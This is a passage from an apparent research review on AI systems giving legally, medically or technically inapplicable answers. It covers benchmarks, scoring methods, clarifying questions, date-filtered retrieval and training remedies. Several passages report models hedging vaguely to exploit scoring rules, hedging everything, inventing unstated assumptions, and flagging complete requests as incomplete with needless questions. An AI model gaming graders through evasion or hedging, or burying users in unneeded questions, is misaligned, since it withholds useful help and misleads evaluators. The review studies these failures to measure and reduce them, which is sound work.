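A test that rewards caution can also reward vagueness. The answer "You usually have 30 days, but rules vary, so consult a lawyer" is hard to fault but doesn't help the veteran. *MIRA* (2026), an audit of medical answers, scores evasion and the density of disclaimers separately, so that neither can be mistaken for a useful answer. *PReMISE* (2026) tells graders to treat constant hedging that avoids any checkable claim as a sign that a response is exploiting the scoring rules.

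When measuring inapplicable content, graders should credit a condition only if it states which fact changes the answer and what the answer becomes. For example, "60 days if a federal agency is a party" should get credit, but "exceptions may apply" should not.

Automatic scoring can also miss inapplicable content. The standard French corporate tax rate was 33⅓% in 2018, then 31%, 28%, 26.5% and, from 2022, 25%. A program that only searches for the right number would accept a response that listed all five. Nicolaysen's scorer prevents this by requiring exactly one number on a marked answer line, but it would also reject a good conditional answer with two numbers. In the first run, it couldn't parse 94% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers, so that model's score of 0.5% is a poor measure of its knowledge of Norwegian law.

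### Multiple choice, expert grading and execution

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, and the wrong-context answer can be one of the options. But a model may choose a listed answer it would never have written, which makes GPT-5's 84% share of outdated answers in the medical test hard to interpret. In Nicolaysen's first run, Claude Opus 5.5 had to write the number itself. It gave 465 wrong numbers, and only 106 (23%) matched an earlier or later value on record for the same rule. The two tests also differ in field and model, so the gap can't be attributed to the format alone, and the two shares aren't comparable.

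The form of a question can affect a model's score as much as its subject does. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains questions that apply Chinese, Californian and German law to the same facts. GPT-5.6 got 99.6% right when the question named one legal system and offered several conclusions. When it had to choose the conclusion for each of the three systems from a shared list, it got all three right only 43.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell much less, from 98.3% to 86.9%.

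Both of GPT-5.6's scores are hard to interpret. A question entered the benchmark only if three other models agreed on its answer, which favors questions that models find easy. On the matching task, GPT-5.6 scored only 47–51% on each legal system, so it probably got none of the three right on around 40% of the questions. If it had only swapped two systems, it would still have got the third right. Some of the failures may therefore come from the other wrong options or the answer format rather than from confusing one country's law with another's.

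Yes/no questions are an even weaker measure. In the test of German amendments, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40% of the time when given no documents, but its legal reasoning was never fully correct. Many of the right outcomes were probably guesses.

Expert grading suits open-ended advice and contract clauses, which have no single number to look up and may be wrong because they leave out an exception. Its main drawbacks are cost and disagreement among experts. Experts also need the background to each case, such as the emails behind the bakery's contract.

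Running code gives a clear result without a grader and could also measure the wrong-context share directly. Researchers would run every failed program on the library's other releases and count how many pass. Passing on another release is good evidence that the code is inapplicable rather than simply wrong, provided that the tests cover the behavior that changed. Law and medicine have no equivalent test. The closest substitute is a dated list of values like Nicolaysen's, which works only for rules that can be stated as a number.

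## What reduces inapplicable content?

Inapplicable content has at least three causes: the prompt lacks the deciding fact, the model favors its default over the right variant, or the model never learned the right variant. A remedy for one may not fix the others. A tenant who adds "I live in New South Wales" to a question has supplied the missing fact, but the model still can't state a New South Wales rule it never learned.

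### Stating the context

The easiest remedy is for the user to state the place, the date and the people involved. This works best when those facts are all the model lacks. Most answers about non-US brain scans were still wrong when the prompt named the guideline, and stating the library release barely improved code completion. If the problem is that the model defaults to one version, a reminder to check which version applies can help, as it did for some models in the Chinese civil law study.

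Users also leave facts out because they don't know which ones matter. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 undergraduates read about real civil cases for two minutes each and then write requests for legal advice from memory. The law students among them included 86.6% of the key details, and the others included 68.1%. When three models from earlier in 2026 answered requests with missing details, they explicitly pointed out the gap only 4–7% of the time and simply predicted the verdict 34–41% of the time.

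A model can instead state its assumptions, but a vague condition is little help. *Strategic Information Gathering in Legal AI* (Taranukhin, 2026) gives the example of a traveler whose airline refuses to pay for a delay. The traveler doesn't mention a country, and the sample answer suggests citing Canada's air passenger rules "if applicable". Those rules cover flights to, from and within Canada, and stating this would let the traveler check whether they apply.

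### Do clarifying questions help?

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment used 432 Chinese civil judgments. For each one, they wrote one complete consultation and one that left out details central to the dispute. Models had to predict whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. They could first ask up to three questions of another model, which played the user and knew the facts. The scores measure agreement with the court, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

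| Model | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, with questions | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

Questions closed between 26% and 40% of the gap for these three models. Across all ten models in the study, the average gain was 0.041, and two models got slightly worse.

Whether asking helps depends on the question. In a separate test, the researchers prepared some dialogues whose questions recovered the missing facts and others whose questions didn't. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 with the first kind and 0.386 with the second, which was lower than its score without asking any questions. The other two models in the table showed the same pattern. When the simulated user first gave a wrong or incomplete answer and then corrected it, Opus scored 0.450, so only about a fifth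 of its gain from asking remained.

*InfoGatherer* (Taranukhin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a better method for choosing questions. Its system retrieves documents, uses them to identify which facts would distinguish the possible answers, and asks about the fact that should reduce its uncertainty most. It can assign belief to a group of answers, such as "A or B", without dividing that belief between them. On 211 bar exam questions with facts removed, GPT-5-nano reached 66.5% accuracy with this method, in an average of 5.9 turns, compared with 17.1% when it decided for itself whether to ask.

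That comparison favors *InfoGatherer*, because an existing question-planning method scored only 32.8% with GPT-5-nano, and guessing among the four options would score 25%. With Qwen3 32B, the same method scored 60.8% and *InfoGatherer* scored 64.3%, so the advantage over a good alternative may be small.

Neither study isolates the effect of asking where the user lives, which is the most important question for law. All of the *LexPilot* cases fall under Chinese law, and the missing details are facts such as who paid for a house. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (2025) describes a system that has the user pick a location from a menu and then generates questions about whatever else is missing. Wang and Suresh also favor asking for location, but say that such questions still need testing with users.

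### How many questions are too many?

When prompted to ask only when necessary, Claude Opus 5 recognized 84% of the incomplete consultations in *LexPilot*, but it also treated 39% of the complete ones as incomplete. Half of the consultations in the test were incomplete, so about a third of its requests for information were unnecessary. If only one consultation in ten were incomplete, the same rates would make about four in five requests unnecessary, with about 35 unnecessary requests and 8 useful ones per hundred consultations.

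*InsufficiencyBench* shows the same difficulty. It covers 24 US jurisdictions with 58 legal questions and 144 versions of them with important facts removed. Half of the ten leading models tested found no more than about 44% of the missing facts. Models either hedged everything or made up an assumption without saying so. None both handled the incomplete questions properly and answered the complete ones directly.

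Scoring rules can encourage excessive questions. *InsufficiencyBench* and a similar test in *Thomson* both use F2, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged gaps that are real) with recall *R* (the share of real gaps that the model flags):

F2 = 5*PR* ÷ (4*P* + *R*)

One question in *Thomson* is about a goat that injured two farmhands, and it leaves out the state and the goat's owner. A model that asks for both facts and for two irrelevant ones gets an F2 score of 0.83, while a model that asks only for the state gets 0.56. F2 gives more weight to recall than to precision, which is reasonable if missing a fact could make someone lose their case. But a developer who optimized for F2 alone would probably get a chatbot that tires users with irrelevant questions.

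A system can ask fewer questions by saving the user's location after asking for it once and by skipping any question whose answer wouldn't change the advice. Simply instructing a model to ask more questions is riskier. According to *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), prompting models to ask questions in an earlier medical test lowered their diagnostic performance by 11% compared with immediate diagnosis.

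### Why search finds the wrong version

Retrieval can supply a rule that the model never learned, if the search finds the right variant. Many systems convert the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then return the passages closest to the question. Two versions of a rule are about the same subject, so they are almost equally close to the question. *TEMPS* (2026) treats relevance to the topic and fit in time as complementary, and this kind of search mostly captures relevance to the topic.

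A simpler measure of similarity shows how little text an important change can involve. *NitiBench+* compares two versions of a Thai statute by their three-character sequences. If *T(x)* is the set of these sequences in text *x*, the distance between texts *a* and *b* is:

*d(a, b)* = 1 − |*T(a)* ∩ *T(b)*| ÷ |*T(a)* ∪ *T(b)*|

Identical texts have a distance of 0, and texts with no sequences in common have a distance of 1. Suppose a passage has 100 distinct sequences, and an amendment doubles a deadline by changing "30 days" to "60 days". The amendment replaces three sequences with new ones, so the distance is only 1 − (97 ÷ 103), or about 0.06.

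Some amendments to the Thai statutes changed a legal rule, while others changed only the wording. A 1941 bankruptcy provision protected good-faith buyers from the effects of "the two preceding sections". A 1999 amendment replaced that phrase with "Section 115", so buyers lost protection from the effects of one of the two sections. Applying the amended text to a 1996 case gives a different answer. An amendment to the divorce law replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" but kept the equal division of property. When models received the current text instead of the text that governed the case, their scores fell by 0.45 points out of 10 if the amendment had changed the relevant rule, but didn't fall if it had changed only the wording.

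Similarity can also lead a model to give rules that apply in a different place. Two states' rules on tenants' deposits may use nearly the same words, and tenants often ask about them without naming their state.

Sometimes the right version isn't in the collection. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that many collections may hold only current law, so a question about past law retrieves the current text. Cymbler and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval never returned the right version for their questions on French tax law. This result is extreme partly because they chose questions whose answers the current text almost never contains.

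### Filtering by date, place and status

A metadata filter removes passages that don't match the case before the search ranks the rest. Each passage needs labels, such as the dates when it was in force, the place it covers and whether a court has overruled it. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, built such a filter into LegalSearch-R1, a search agent for Chinese law. Its collection holds every historical version of 16 major statutes, and its search has four steps:

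1. A language model extracts dates, article numbers and legal keywords from the query.
2. The filter keeps only provisions that were in force at the extracted date.
3. Three searches rank those provisions by exact keywords, similarity of meaning and shared words.
4. A formula combines the ranks: score = 3 ÷ (60 + keyword rank) + 2 ÷ (60 + meaning rank) + 1 ÷ (60 + shared-word rank).

In one case, an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, the question was whether an audio-recorded will could override a notarized one. The filter returned the old Inheritance Law, which did not allow this. The comparison systems applied the 2021 Civil Code and concluded that the recorded will could override the notarized one.

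When reciting the text of an article as it stood in a given year, LegalSearch-R1 scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the true text, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model without search, scored 63.3. But reciting an article is close to looking it up, and the advantage mostly disappeared on the other six tasks, where LegalSearch-R1 averaged 49.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 48.4. The comparison also doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because LegalSearch-R1 had extra training and its own statute collection.

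*NitiBench+* isolates the filter's effect better. Thirteen open-weight models searched either current Thai law or the law in force on the date of the court's decision. The filter raised scores by 0.11 points out of 10 on cases involving amended law and by 0.47 on cases involving repealed law. When the models were given the sections the court had cited, using the right version instead of the current one raised scores by 0.25 and 0.79 points, so the filter achieved about half of the possible gain. The filter can't help when the search misses the relevant section, and the search found the right sections only 48% of the time even with the filter. It also can't help a model that doesn't search. Muse Glimmer, which searched often, gained 1.51 points on repealed law, while several small models that rarely or never searched gained nothing.

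Prior and colleagues also found that accuracy in German law dropped substantially when they removed the date filter. There is much less evidence for filters on place and status. A status filter would have missed one of the errors in the commercial legal tools, because *Reynolds* was still good law even though *Casey*, the case it relied on, was not.

### When the date is the legal question

A legal dispute usually involves several dates, so a date filter has to use the right one. Suppose a Chinese company signs a contract in 2019, makes a late delivery in 2021, and is sued in 2023. The Civil Code took effect between the signing and the delivery. Under the transitional rules described in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, the Code would normally govern a dispute about the delivery, while the old Contract Law would generally govern a dispute about whether the contract was validly formed.

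If the software extracts only "2019" from the question, the filter will remove the Code, and the model won't receive the law that applies to the delivery dispute. This could be worse than having no filter, just as supplying the wrong region's medical guidance was worse than supplying none. If the software extracts the whole period from 2019 to 2023, the filter will keep both versions, and the model will still have to select the right one.

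More detailed dates solve only part of the problem. *TimelyRAG* (2026) separates the date a document became available from the period it covers, and prioritizes the period. This helps with a 2026 article about the law of 2019, but it doesn't determine whether signing or delivery counts. *NitiBench+* avoids the issue by giving the search tool the date of the court's decision, which a real user asking about a new dispute wouldn't have.

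A safer design might retrieve the transitional rules first, then both versions of the provision, and have the model state which date it used and why. A lawyer could then at least check the choice. Dates on statutes also don't reflect changes made by courts, whose binding decisions can change what a provision means without changing its text. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* calls this "interpretive time".

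### Training on the differences

Developers can also change what the model has learned. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts*, Huang and colleagues took current recommendations from US cancer guidelines and asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, whether each was correct. When the model answered no, they recorded its alternative answer and how it differed from the recommendation. Not all of these alternatives came from earlier editions of the guidelines, so the training corrected some outdated answers and probably some that were never right.

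They then turned the same updates into four kinds of exercise, based on 2,530 invented patient cases. Short-answer questions, fill-in-the-blank questions, and questions with several correct options each dealt with one patient. The fourth kind, extended matching, gave several similar patients and one shared list of answers, so the right answer for one patient was a tempting wrong answer for another, much like inapplicable content.

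The main test was 1,992 real cancer cases in which the model had to determine the stage of the disease.

| Training | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 50.7% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 61.5% | 50.9% |
| Several correct options | 61.7% | 55.1% |
| Short answer | 62.7% | 52.1% |
| Extended matching | 64.8% | 59.6% |

Most of the improvement in choosing the stage came from training on the updates in any format, since even the weakest format added 3.9 points. Extended matching scored 2.1 points higher than the next best format, and its advantage was larger when the reasoning also had to be right. Extended matching brought the small model close to GPT-5.4, which scored 65.1% without this training. Putting retrieved guidance in the prompt helped less, raising accuracy to about 60%. One method of editing the model's weights reached 63.8%, but the model's score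 on a broader test of conversations with clinicians fell from 0.247 to 0.099.

Extended matching still left the stage wrong in more than a third of cases. The results cover only cancer and small models and don't show how many of the remaining errors match older guidance. This kind of training also needs repeating whenever the guidance changes. Guidelines for the most common type of lung cancer go through four to six versions a year, according to the researchers' expert review.

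Training on current US guidance mainly gives a model a better default. It doesn't teach the model when that default is wrong, such as for a French patient or a review of treatment given in 2019. Training a habit, such as including dates in searches, may be more useful. Fan and colleagues rewarded LegalSearch-R1 for correct answers to questions that often mentioned a year, and it learned to put dates in its searches. It made 502 such searches on the main test questions, while the comparison search agents made between 97 and 227.

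Training a model further on local text doesn't always solve the problem either. *NitiBench+* includes nine models trained further on Thai or legal text, but they showed little more knowledge of Thai law than the comparison models.

### Checks outside the model

The last remedy is to catch the error after the model makes it, whatever the cause. For code, this means running the tests on the exact releases the project lists. That exposes functions that crash, but detecting a silent change like the one in SciPy's `stats.mode` requires a test that checks the shape of the result.

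For legal advice, medical advice and contracts, a reviewer could instead answer five questions about each important claim or clause:

1. Place: Which country, state or court system does the source cover, and is the case there?
2. Date: Which event decides the governing date, and was this text in force then?
3. Version: Which edition or release does the answer assume, and which one applies here?
4. People: Whom does the rule cover, and do these parties or this patient fit?
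5. Stage and document: At what stage, or in what kind of document, does this belong?

The first three questions don't reveal the problem with the veteran's 30-day answer, but the fourth should, because the other party is a federal agency. In the bakery's contract, the fifth question would show that the guarantor and the completion accounts don't belong. The clause that removes the designer's limit on liability could still go unnoticed, because it suits many design contracts.

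A list like this prompts reviewers to ask whether a source applies, but a reviewer who doesn't know about the exception for federal agencies may still look at "People", see a civil case and move on. Reviewers can also tick boxes without checking anything, so it is probably better to have them write down each answer and where they found it.

This list is untested. Taranukhin and Shwartz proposed the nearest equivalent, the warrant framework, but their small pilot didn't test whether reviewers who use it catch more errors. Researchers could run a fairly simple direct test of the list by planting real but inapplicable rules in a set of drafts, giving half of the reviewers the list, and comparing how many errors each group caught, how many sound passages they flagged, and how long they took. Time matters because asking five questions about each of 40 claims requires 200 checks, and a reviewer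 who finds nothing in the first 100 may stop reading carefully.
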